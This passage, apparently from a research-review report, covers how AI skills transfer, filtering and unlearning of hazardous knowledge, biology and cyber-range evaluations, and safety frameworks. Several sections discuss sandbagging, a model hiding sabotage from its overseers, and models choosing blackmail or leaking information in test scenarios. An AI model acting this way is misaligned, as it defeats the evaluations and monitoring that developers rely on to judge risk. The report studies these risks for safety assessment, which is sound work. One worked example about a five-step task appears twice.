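index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests).

The individual scores are a better guide than the index, which is based on relative gains. A relative gain is the rise in a score divided by the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. The copy trained with reinforcement learning has an index of about 80 for reasoning outside mathematics, but that would fall to about 15 without the planning test, where its score rose more than sixfold. A copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning has an index of 741.5, mainly because its mathematics improved so little.

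Even the rise in planning scores may not reflect better planning. All three copies scored between 65% and 70% on that test, however they had trained, which suggests that the original model often failed to answer in the expected form. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes this problem in a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Imitation raised the model's score on a standard mathematics test from 13% to 55%, partly because it learned to lay out its answers correctly. Reinforcement learning added another 10 points, which is better evidence of a transferable skill.

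Some of the apparent losses from imitation may also be changes in how the model responds, rather than lost skills. When Huan and colleagues asked the imitation-trained model for a resignation email, its response treated the request as a difficult problem, repeating "Wait" many times. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did, which may be why it did less harm.

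### New skills or better use of old ones

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared training on mathematics with training on conversation. They trained each copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts of one kind. A program checked the final answers in mathematics, while another AI model, trained on human preferences, scored the whole reply in conversation.

| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on conversation |
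|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Conversation (wins against an older GPT-4) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

The mathematics problems included almost no programming, yet the programming score rose by 24 points. Better formatting probably doesn't explain most of that rise, because copies of the model that learned by imitation improved by only four to six points. The researchers sorted the mistakes in mathematics by type and found that faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, while formatting errors were rare from the start.

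More surprisingly, training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The copy trained on conversation was trained without reference answers, but Yin and colleagues suggest that the AI scoring its replies may have recognised good reasoning. They also found that training on only 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and programming.

A model is unlikely to learn much programming from 1,000 conversations. It probably had most of the skill already, and the training helped it use that skill, just as a student who learns to read questions carefully does better in every exam. If so, the spread of improvement across skills is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Programming and mathematics could use separate parts of the model and still improve together because the training corrected a bad habit that had hurt both.

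Researchers disagree about how much this explains. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) attributes to Yue and colleagues the view that much of the gain comes from making the model more likely to pick solutions it could already find. If so, the untrained model should catch up given enough attempts. Yin and colleagues tested this on difficult competition problems, and the trained copies were still ahead after 32 attempts. That is evidence of some new ability, although the untrained model might have caught up after hundreds of attempts.

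### Learning to finish a job

Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. In 1,000 of these, the model had to change existing software. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the change passed, or zero if it broke a feature that had worked before.

The model improved on all six outside programming benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On one that involves adding features to existing software, its score rose from 31% to 43.4%. The 20-point gain is less certain because that benchmark has only 20 tasks, and the model went from solving one to solving five. But those tasks were much longer than any in the training, and the researchers had collected their training tasks before the benchmark came out.

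The original model usually came close even when it failed. On the new-features benchmark, its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the requested change. Mehta and colleagues compared the two models' attempts on tasks that only the trained model solved. The original model had overlooked requirements, tested its work too narrowly, broken existing features or relied on unchecked assumptions, while the trained model avoided these mistakes. The researchers conclude that the trained model had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than more about programming.

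That conclusion is plausible, though the researchers read only cases in which the training had worked. It also fits an earlier result from the same group, in which training on long office tasks that involved no software engineering raised a model's score on a programming benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. Someone who learns to reread the instructions before handing in a spreadsheet may well do the same with a program. Checking one's work is a better example of Greenblatt's integrated skills than knowing the commands of a programming language, because it can help with almost any long task.

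### Tasks without a clear right answer

In nearly all these experiments, researchers could use a program or a list of correct answers to check whether the model had succeeded. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. If skills transferred freely between tasks, the rapid progress on verifiable tasks should have produced better research too.

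The usual explanation for AI's uneven abilities is that developers can train models much more easily when a computer can check the answer. Yin and colleagues' results partly support this. Training on mathematics improved conversation less than training on conversation did, but it still produced about 71% of the latter's gain in wins against GPT-4 and 45% of its gain on a second conversation test. A good deal of the benefit carried over from a subject with checkable answers to an open-ended one, at least when another AI model judged the replies.

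A conversation is also much easier than a research project, so when finished models write papers that fail, we can't tell whether their skills didn't spread or research demands more. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on LessWrong, adds that a task may look unverifiable partly because of what current models are bad at. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models. If research improves soon after verifiable skills do, the gap may be a delay, but a gap that keeps widening would be evidence that the skills are more separate.

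### Leaving a subject out of training

Removing a skill tests more directly whether it is separate from the others. Developers also have a practical reason to try it, since they could release a model with less worry if it lost its knowledge of biological weapons and kept everything else.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, which was between 8% and 9% of the documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which kept those that looked harmless.

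The researchers used multiple-choice biology questions to check what the models had failed to learn. The questions stand in for dangerous knowledge but aren't dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model had to judge each answer separately, so that it couldn't compare them.

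The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version. They showed no overall decline on tests of everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) from relevant scientific papers.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual medical words and phrases instead of discarding whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. This finer filtering matters because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

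The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams. One of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, but equally well in other sciences and in non-science subjects. On medical text, it predicted words only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

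The slight loss in biology makes sense if medicine and biology share some facts. The absence of any wider loss is strong evidence that a model can lack knowledge of a whole subject and keep its other abilities. But these models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped improving theirs once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the original biology test. Kimi K2.7 Code has about 145 times as many parameters as theirs. Neither experiment could test whether a much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related subjects.

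### Removing knowledge after training

Removing a subject that a model has already learned is much harder. Researchers call this *unlearning*, and they usually train the model to scramble its internal processing of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried one such method, circuit breaking, on their unfiltered model. It worked about as well as filtering in ordinary tests, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions.

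They then trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no hazardous biology added. The model treated with circuit breaking quickly recovered much of its score, while the filtered models did not improve. The articles could hardly have taught the missing material, so circuit breaking must have hidden the knowledge without erasing it. Rathi and Radford found a similar difference when they retrained their models on medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the model trained with the finest filter needed 13 times as much text as one that had undergone unlearning. Testing a model straight after unlearning can therefore make a skill look easier to remove alone than it is.

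Filtering doesn't always prevent relearning either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes Evo 2, a model that works with DNA instead of ordinary language. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to predict one property of a human virus. The model's general knowledge of DNA may have made this easier to learn.

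### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their models an "open-book" exam. They wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. This time the filtered models did well, because they could use what they read even though they had never learned the subject. A filtered model with a search tool could do the same, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that filtering alone offers only limited guarantees.

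Circuit breaking did prevent models from answering, even when they were given the summary. It seems to have interfered with their ability to process the subject at all. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack, but no combination withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the text.

The open-book exam doesn't show that a filtered model could carry out a difficult project. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary, so the models only had to find a fact and match it to an answer. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can search for such information may not need the model to find it. The result would be more worrying if the model could work out from a hundred papers which steps to try, in what order, and what to do when one failed.

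### Knowledge compared with planning and reasoning

These experiments are fairly strong evidence that a small language model can know almost nothing about one subject and still perform normally in most others, provided it never learned that subject. In that respect, factual knowledge is more like Greenblatt's attached tool than his integrated skill.

Planning and reasoning differ from medical knowledge, partly because they are hard to filter out of training data. Medical text contains recognisable terms, but people plan in recipes, chess commentaries, detective novels and emails about moving house. A filter that removed every example would leave a model very little to learn from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

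The training experiments also suggest that reasoning and work habits spread more widely than facts do. Training on mathematics improved programming in two models, and training on office work improved it in a third. But science scores rose 15 points in one mathematics experiment and not at all in the other, so even closely related subjects don't always benefit. Some of the improvement in untrained skills probably came from models making better use of what they could already do. These studies measured exams, conversation and computer work, so they provide little evidence about practical laboratory work.

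The parts of a model that do the reasoning may still be partly separate from the rest. Han and colleagues disrupted formal reasoning while largely sparing language. But even if reasoning is separate from language, a single reasoning system could serve chemistry, programming and household planning. Removing the facts of chemistry from the model would then leave that system intact, and the model could still use any chemistry given in the prompt.

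None of this settles Greenblatt's original question about superhuman skills, because the studies measured ordinary performance on benchmarks and didn't involve moving a superhuman skill into a weak model. A useful experiment for judging risk would be to train a strong programming model without any text about computer security and then ask it to find security flaws. If it failed at first but succeeded after reading a security textbook, it would have lacked only the knowledge. If it still failed, finding security flaws would depend on more than general programming skill and a set of facts.

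## Whether a high score on a narrow test shows a dangerous capability

Suppose a company finds that its new AI model answers questions about virology experiments better than virologists do. People at the company might conclude that the model could help a user do dangerous laboratory work, or that it is very capable in general and so probably good at hacking too.

Strong correlations between benchmarks make it reasonable to guess that a model with a high score on one narrow test is broadly competent. They don't establish that it has a dangerous capability, because laboratory work also requires equipment, materials and a person to do it, and a written exam involves none of these. A model could also have one dangerous skill without being broadly competent.

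A test can fail to measure what matters for a task, even when both involve the same subject. Ordinary date questions, for example, barely showed how differently the calendar savants DG and RN understood the calendar.

### What developers do with a test score

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon.

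OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines a capability as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones.

These definitions describe what people could do with a model, or what it could do alone, so someone has to decide which test results count as evidence. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's document doesn't describe its tests in detail either.

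Benchmarks are more useful for ruling out a dangerous capability than for confirming one. A model that can't answer basic questions about a procedure is unlikely to be a good guide to it, so a low score is some evidence of safety if the testers got the model to do its best. A high score removes that evidence, but the model may still lack something else that the dangerous task requires.

A researcher who helped run a laboratory trial of AI assistance explains in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026) that companies could once point to biology benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts. By early 2025, models had begun to beat the experts. Anthropic (2026) calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is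 high.

Anthropic adds safeguards when it can't rule out a dangerous capability. It first turned on its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025. A developer that adds safeguards for this reason hasn't necessarily found that its model is dangerous.

The ambiguity also makes firm promises harder to apply. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The current version instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is under control. This avoids relying on a single test, but developers could disagree about what makes an argument strong.

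*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. The researchers scored what companies had promised in writing, so actual practice could be better or worse, and some frameworks have changed since.

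Governments have begun to rely on these frameworks. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. If a framework doesn't specify which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold, an outsider will struggle to prove that the company ignored that threshold.

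### An expert-level exam and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to Chan and colleagues, the best model in the original study answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists correctly answered 22.1% of questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts.

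A developer can report a high score on this test without claiming that its model is dangerous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam among the best models on the test, but describes the result as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Beam was also given only the questions without images. Of the 279 questions in the version its developers describe, 172 need an image, so Beam's score doesn't show whether it could interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

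*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models could help beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' filters for dangerous biology questions turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

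The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

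Before the trial, the researchers decided to measure success mainly by whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people succeeded that the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The data are compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or multiplying it by 2.6. If access had really doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the improvement only about 36% of the time. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it.

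Other results suggest the models helped a little. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This second comparison is weaker evidence, though, because it excludes people who dropped out and was one of several the researchers made. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked in the study.

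Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that those models don't have a very large effect on novices, but a modest benefit is more likely than none.

The result surprised experts and skilled forecasters, who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Several later lowered their estimates of the risk, according to METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. They thought the chance of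 a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI.

### Why the exam and the trial disagreed

One possible reason is that beginners couldn't make good use of the models. Virologists wrote the exam questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter or what to ask next. A model that scores 43.8% also gets more than half of the questions wrong, and a beginner would have trouble noticing a wrong answer.

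The participants' behaviour partly fits this explanation. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. If lack of skill was the problem, participants probably lacked skill at asking the models questions and judging their answers, despite four hours of training before the trial.

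Laboratory work also depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people learn from experience and find hard to put into words. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than anything else, including any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique should look.

But lack of practical skill can't be the whole explanation. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, though the researchers had expected this to be difficult without a teacher. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that people shouldn't rely on inexperience as protection against misuse. The cell-growing results support their claim about basic skills, but the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory.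 Hong and colleagues didn't test whether participants could obtain the materials or build such a laboratory themselves.

A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and others at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND read the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a planning step in the DNA task that requires only a computer. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

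By the new count, only 29 people reached the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did succeed. The rate would be 21% if we assumed that all 56 participants had started with a workable plan. The people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so giving everyone correct advice wouldn't necessarily have raised the success rate to 41%. But many participants failed before their manual skill mattered.

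This also makes a high score weaker evidence of broad competence. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their results on the Virology Capabilities Test and on tests of the same kind of DNA planning, yet the models often gave beginners wrong advice on a planning problem in the same subject. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poorly written requests much worse than 2026 models do, so the models' mistakes were partly a result of the users' inexperience.

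The age of the models matters most for anyone judging today's risk. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect a new trial to find more benefit. But better advice would help most with planning, and might help less with tasks where people know the right step but carry it out badly. Only another trial with people can measure the combined effect.

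Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Two earlier studies of planning and information, including one in which OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of its 100 participants, found that AI made no significant difference. Newer models may explain the larger benefit, but the studies used different tasks, and none of the three tested laboratory work.

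Trials like Hong's take too long to run before every release. Hong's cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was under way. METR's post suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what the faster benchmarks mean. That could work for a model the developer can restrict later, but it would be much riskier for one that anybody can download, because the developer couldn't take it back if a trial found a serious danger.

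### Hacking puzzles and whole networks

In a cyberattack, a model with the right software tools can act without a human turning its advice into physical work, so testers can imitate the real activity much more closely. But the results still depend on how much of an attack the test includes.

In a common short test called *capture the flag*, the model has to exploit a security flaw to find a hidden piece of text. The test's designers have usually planted the flaw, so there is one to find. Someone attacking a company's network has to find out whether there is a way in, move from one machine to another and keep track of a long plan. A model could solve many of these puzzles and still lose track of the plan halfway through an attack. Testers therefore also use *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model has to complete the whole attack.

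In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended cyber range at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anyone who had relied on earlier models' failures would have had little time to prepare for one that succeeded.

In December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a much harder simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened against attack and its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in, so the models found one by doing original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

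The result shows that the models can plan and complete a long attack on a hardened network, which a set of separate puzzles could not have shown. But some of the test conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than intended. A real company might notice an intruder and shut it out, so the result doesn't show that the models would succeed against any well-defended business.

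OpenAI had already announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High.

A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical in two ways. One is to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The other is to devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. The range resembles the second much more than the first, because one simulated network can't represent many real systems. The institute thinks its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

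OpenAI based its August decision on preliminary tests and expert judgement. It then paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and monitored the model for risky actions, including during training. If it had waited for the institute's results, these protections would have started four months later.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the range suggested that it lacked an ability the later models had. But it would have been a mistake to conclude from this failure that AI in general was far from carrying out such an attack.

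### When a safety argument depends on weak capabilities

A developer may also have to judge whether its model could cause serious harm by acting against the developer's wishes. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for *misaligned* AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The threshold applies when people rely heavily on a model that has access to sensitive systems and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

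Under Anthropic's policy, the argument that such a model is safe may at first rest heavily on what it can't do. If a model couldn't sabotage a project without somebody noticing, a developer may not have to prove that it would never try to.

METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good goals.

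METR was much less satisfied with the evidence. It described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, it also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Underestimating capability is therefore especially serious when a safety argument rests mainly on the model's capabilities being weak, because the mistake could remove most of the reason to think the model is safe. One wrong capability estimate may not matter much if the argument rests on several good protections. Capability can also change quickly, as it did on the cyber ranges.

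Sabotage would require more than a narrow skill. A model might have to plan over a long period, hide what it was doing and understand how people were checking its work. A high score on a hacking test wouldn't show that it could do all this. A model that scored poorly on a benchmark for one of these abilities might still find another way to achieve the same result.

Low scores are also harder to trust if the model has an incentive to fail. OpenAI lists *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, among the risks for which it is still developing tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Courchesne and colleagues could give children who spoke few words a fairer version of a reasoning test, but a fairer format wouldn't necessarily reveal the abilities of a model that was deliberately underperforming.

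### Tests that don't measure what their names suggest

Even on a test described as a safety test, a high score can reflect something else. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for *agents*, AI models that use tools to carry out tasks. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and asked whether a developer choosing the safest model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's.

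One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each is safe or unsafe. Its main score combines *precision*, the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with *recall*, the share of unsafe records that it catches:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time without reading the records. It catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527. Its score is therefore

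2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702, because it missed more of the unsafe ones. A developer who looked only at the main score would have seen almost no difference between o3-mini and a program that always gives the same answer.

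Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each task they complete. In the audit, a model counted as safer if it completed less. A model that tried to do something harmful and failed could get the same credit as one that refused. The safest model by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did poorly on graduate-level science questions. On R-Judge, it labeled only 4% of the safe records as safe.

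Weakness doesn't fully explain Llama's good result, though. Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse on the science questions, but its AgentHarm safety score was 0.35, compared with Llama's 0.89. To tell inability from refusal, testers would need to check whether each model could complete similar but harmless tasks.

The three benchmarks that most models completed also ranked the same 18 models differently. Wang and colleagues don't treat this as proof that any of the benchmarks is invalid, since each tests different behaviour. AgentHarm scores did agree fairly well with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests written to get round their safeguards. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, though the true figure could be much lower. A score seems more informative about behaviour that closely resembles the test than about safety in general.

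The audit also shows how small comparisons can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising safe records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but among all 18 models the correlation was 0.02. An evaluator who stopped at seven might have reported a trade-off between two kinds of safety that the larger sample didn't support.

Models that scored higher on broad tests of knowledge weren't consistently safer. They were more successful at ordinary customer-service tasks, but somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios.

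### False alarms, false reassurance and correct calls

The same test result can justify a narrow claim but be badly misleading as evidence for a broader one.

| Result | Conclusion someone might draw | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models beat virologists on an exam | They greatly improve beginners' laboratory work | Probably a false alarm |
| Those models made no significant difference in the trial | Later models won't help much either | Possibly false reassurance |
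| GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the hardest cyber range | GPT-5.6 Sol lacks this ability under these conditions | Probably a correct call |
| GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the hardest cyber range | AI is still far from having this ability | False reassurance |
| OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | Stronger safeguards are needed now | A correct call |
| A model scores 0.69 on R-Judge | It can recognise unsafe behaviour | Potentially false reassurance |
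| Anthropic's models had limited capabilities in July 2026 | The risk from misalignment was low | Probably correct, but poorly established |

The false alarm in biology concerns only beginners using the models of mid-2025. The trial didn't test whether those models could help trained biologists, who would be better at asking questions and spotting mistakes. It also doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to add safeguards in May 2025. The company didn't have the results then, and reasonable doubt about safety was enough to justify a precaution.

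The Astra decision was easier to confirm because the institute's test included most of the activity that worried OpenAI, and the model could perform it alone. In biology, somebody still has to be able to ask for a good answer, recognise it and carry it out, and an exam score measures none of those abilities. A developer testing for either danger could learn more by checking what its benchmark omits than by adding another benchmark of the same kind.

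In the cyber case, the false reassurance was brief because newer models soon passed the test that earlier ones had failed. A developer can limit this problem by recording which model and tools were tested and when, and by repeating the test as time passes or when the model or tools change. The developer should also check that the model failed because it lacked the ability, since a capable model could score just as low by refusing, misunderstanding a confusing instruction or deliberately performing poorly.

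## How far one test score should change an estimate of danger

A model that does very well on a coding test is more likely than most to be good at hacking. How much more likely depends on how closely the two abilities are related, and on what else an attack requires. Simple calculations can illustrate both points, but nobody knows the real numbers well enough to calculate a probability of danger this way.

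### What one score predicts about another

Suppose researchers express each model's score as *z*, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the average model. Suppose also that the scores on two tests follow bell curves and correlate at *r*. Models that score *z* on one test will then have an average score on the other of

*rz*,

and their scores will vary around that average with a standard deviation of

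√(1 − *r*²).

If the correlation is 0.43, models that score 2 on the first test will average 0.86 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.903. A score of 2 on the second test is (2 − 0.86) / 0.903 = 1.26 standard deviations above that average, so about 10% of these models will score at least that high.

| Correlation between tests | Chance that a model scoring 2 on one test also reaches 2 on the other | Chance that a model scoring −1 on one test exceeds 1 on the other |
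|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 0.43 | 10% | 5.7% |
| 0.68 | 19% | 1.1% |

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different subjects, and the average among the four newest models in Krakauer's data is 0.43.

If the tests were unrelated, a model with the high score on the first would have a 2.3% chance of reaching 2 on the second, the same as any other model. A correlation of 0.68 makes reaching 2 about eight times as likely, but four out of five models with the high first score would still fall short on the second test.

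A low score is more reassuring when the tested ability correlates strongly with the dangerous one. Whether a developer can ignore even a 1.1% chance that a model has a dangerous capability depends on how much harm missing it would do. If that harm would be 1,000 times the cost of a test that reliably finds the capability, testing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 0.1%.

### When the calculation doesn't apply

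The calculation assumes that a score reflects the same ability in every model. If a developer trains its model on questions like those in the first test, the model's score might rise from 1 to 2 without any other improvement. With a correlation of 0.68, someone using the new score would estimate a 19% chance that the model reaches 2 on the other test. The correct figure, based on its original score, is 3.6%.

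The correlation also applies only to models like those that produced it. Nearly all of those were general-purpose language models, so the figures don't apply to Evo 2, the model that works with DNA. It could fail history exams and still be excellent at designing sequences. Even for language models, the correlation can go out of date. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method of testing, points out that the structure of human abilities is stable over time, while developers keep replacing AI models.

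A *z* score also describes how a model compares with other models, while danger depends on what the model can do. If every model improves, an average one may be able to carry out an attack that only the best could manage a year earlier. Lewis objects that the steps on other scales may not represent equal amounts of ability, and the same objection applies to *z* scores.

### Tasks that need every step

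Suppose a harmful task has five steps, all of them necessary. A model succeeds at four of the steps 90% of the time and at the fifth only 10% of the time. If success at one step doesn't affect the others, its chance of completing the task is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.066, or 6.6%.

Suppose a task has five independent steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 74%, which makes it look much more capable than it is, because its chance of completing the whole task is only about 7%. If a new version succeeds at the weak step 80% of the time, the chance of completing the task rises to 52%, while the average rises only to 88%. If the developer had instead made the four strong steps perfect, the average would have risen to 82% and the chance of completing the task to only 10%.

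In a real task, success at one step may make success at the next more likely. But a model can't complete the task more often than it completes its weakest step, so the original version would succeed at most 10% of the time. The improved version would succeed between 40% and 80% of the time, however the steps are related.

An attacker who can retry a weak step is more likely to get past it. If an attacker could try the 10% step ten times without losing earlier progress, and the tries were independent, the chance of getting past it would be 65%. The chance of completing the whole task would then be 43%, without any improvement in the model.

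*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a measure of general ability that gives weak areas more influence. In a test of ten broad abilities, GPT-5 had an ordinary average of 58% but scored zero for storing long-term memories. Its geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, was only 16%. Fourati then simulated a model with a memory score of 30% and the same other scores. Its ordinary average was 61%, and its geometric mean was about 55%.

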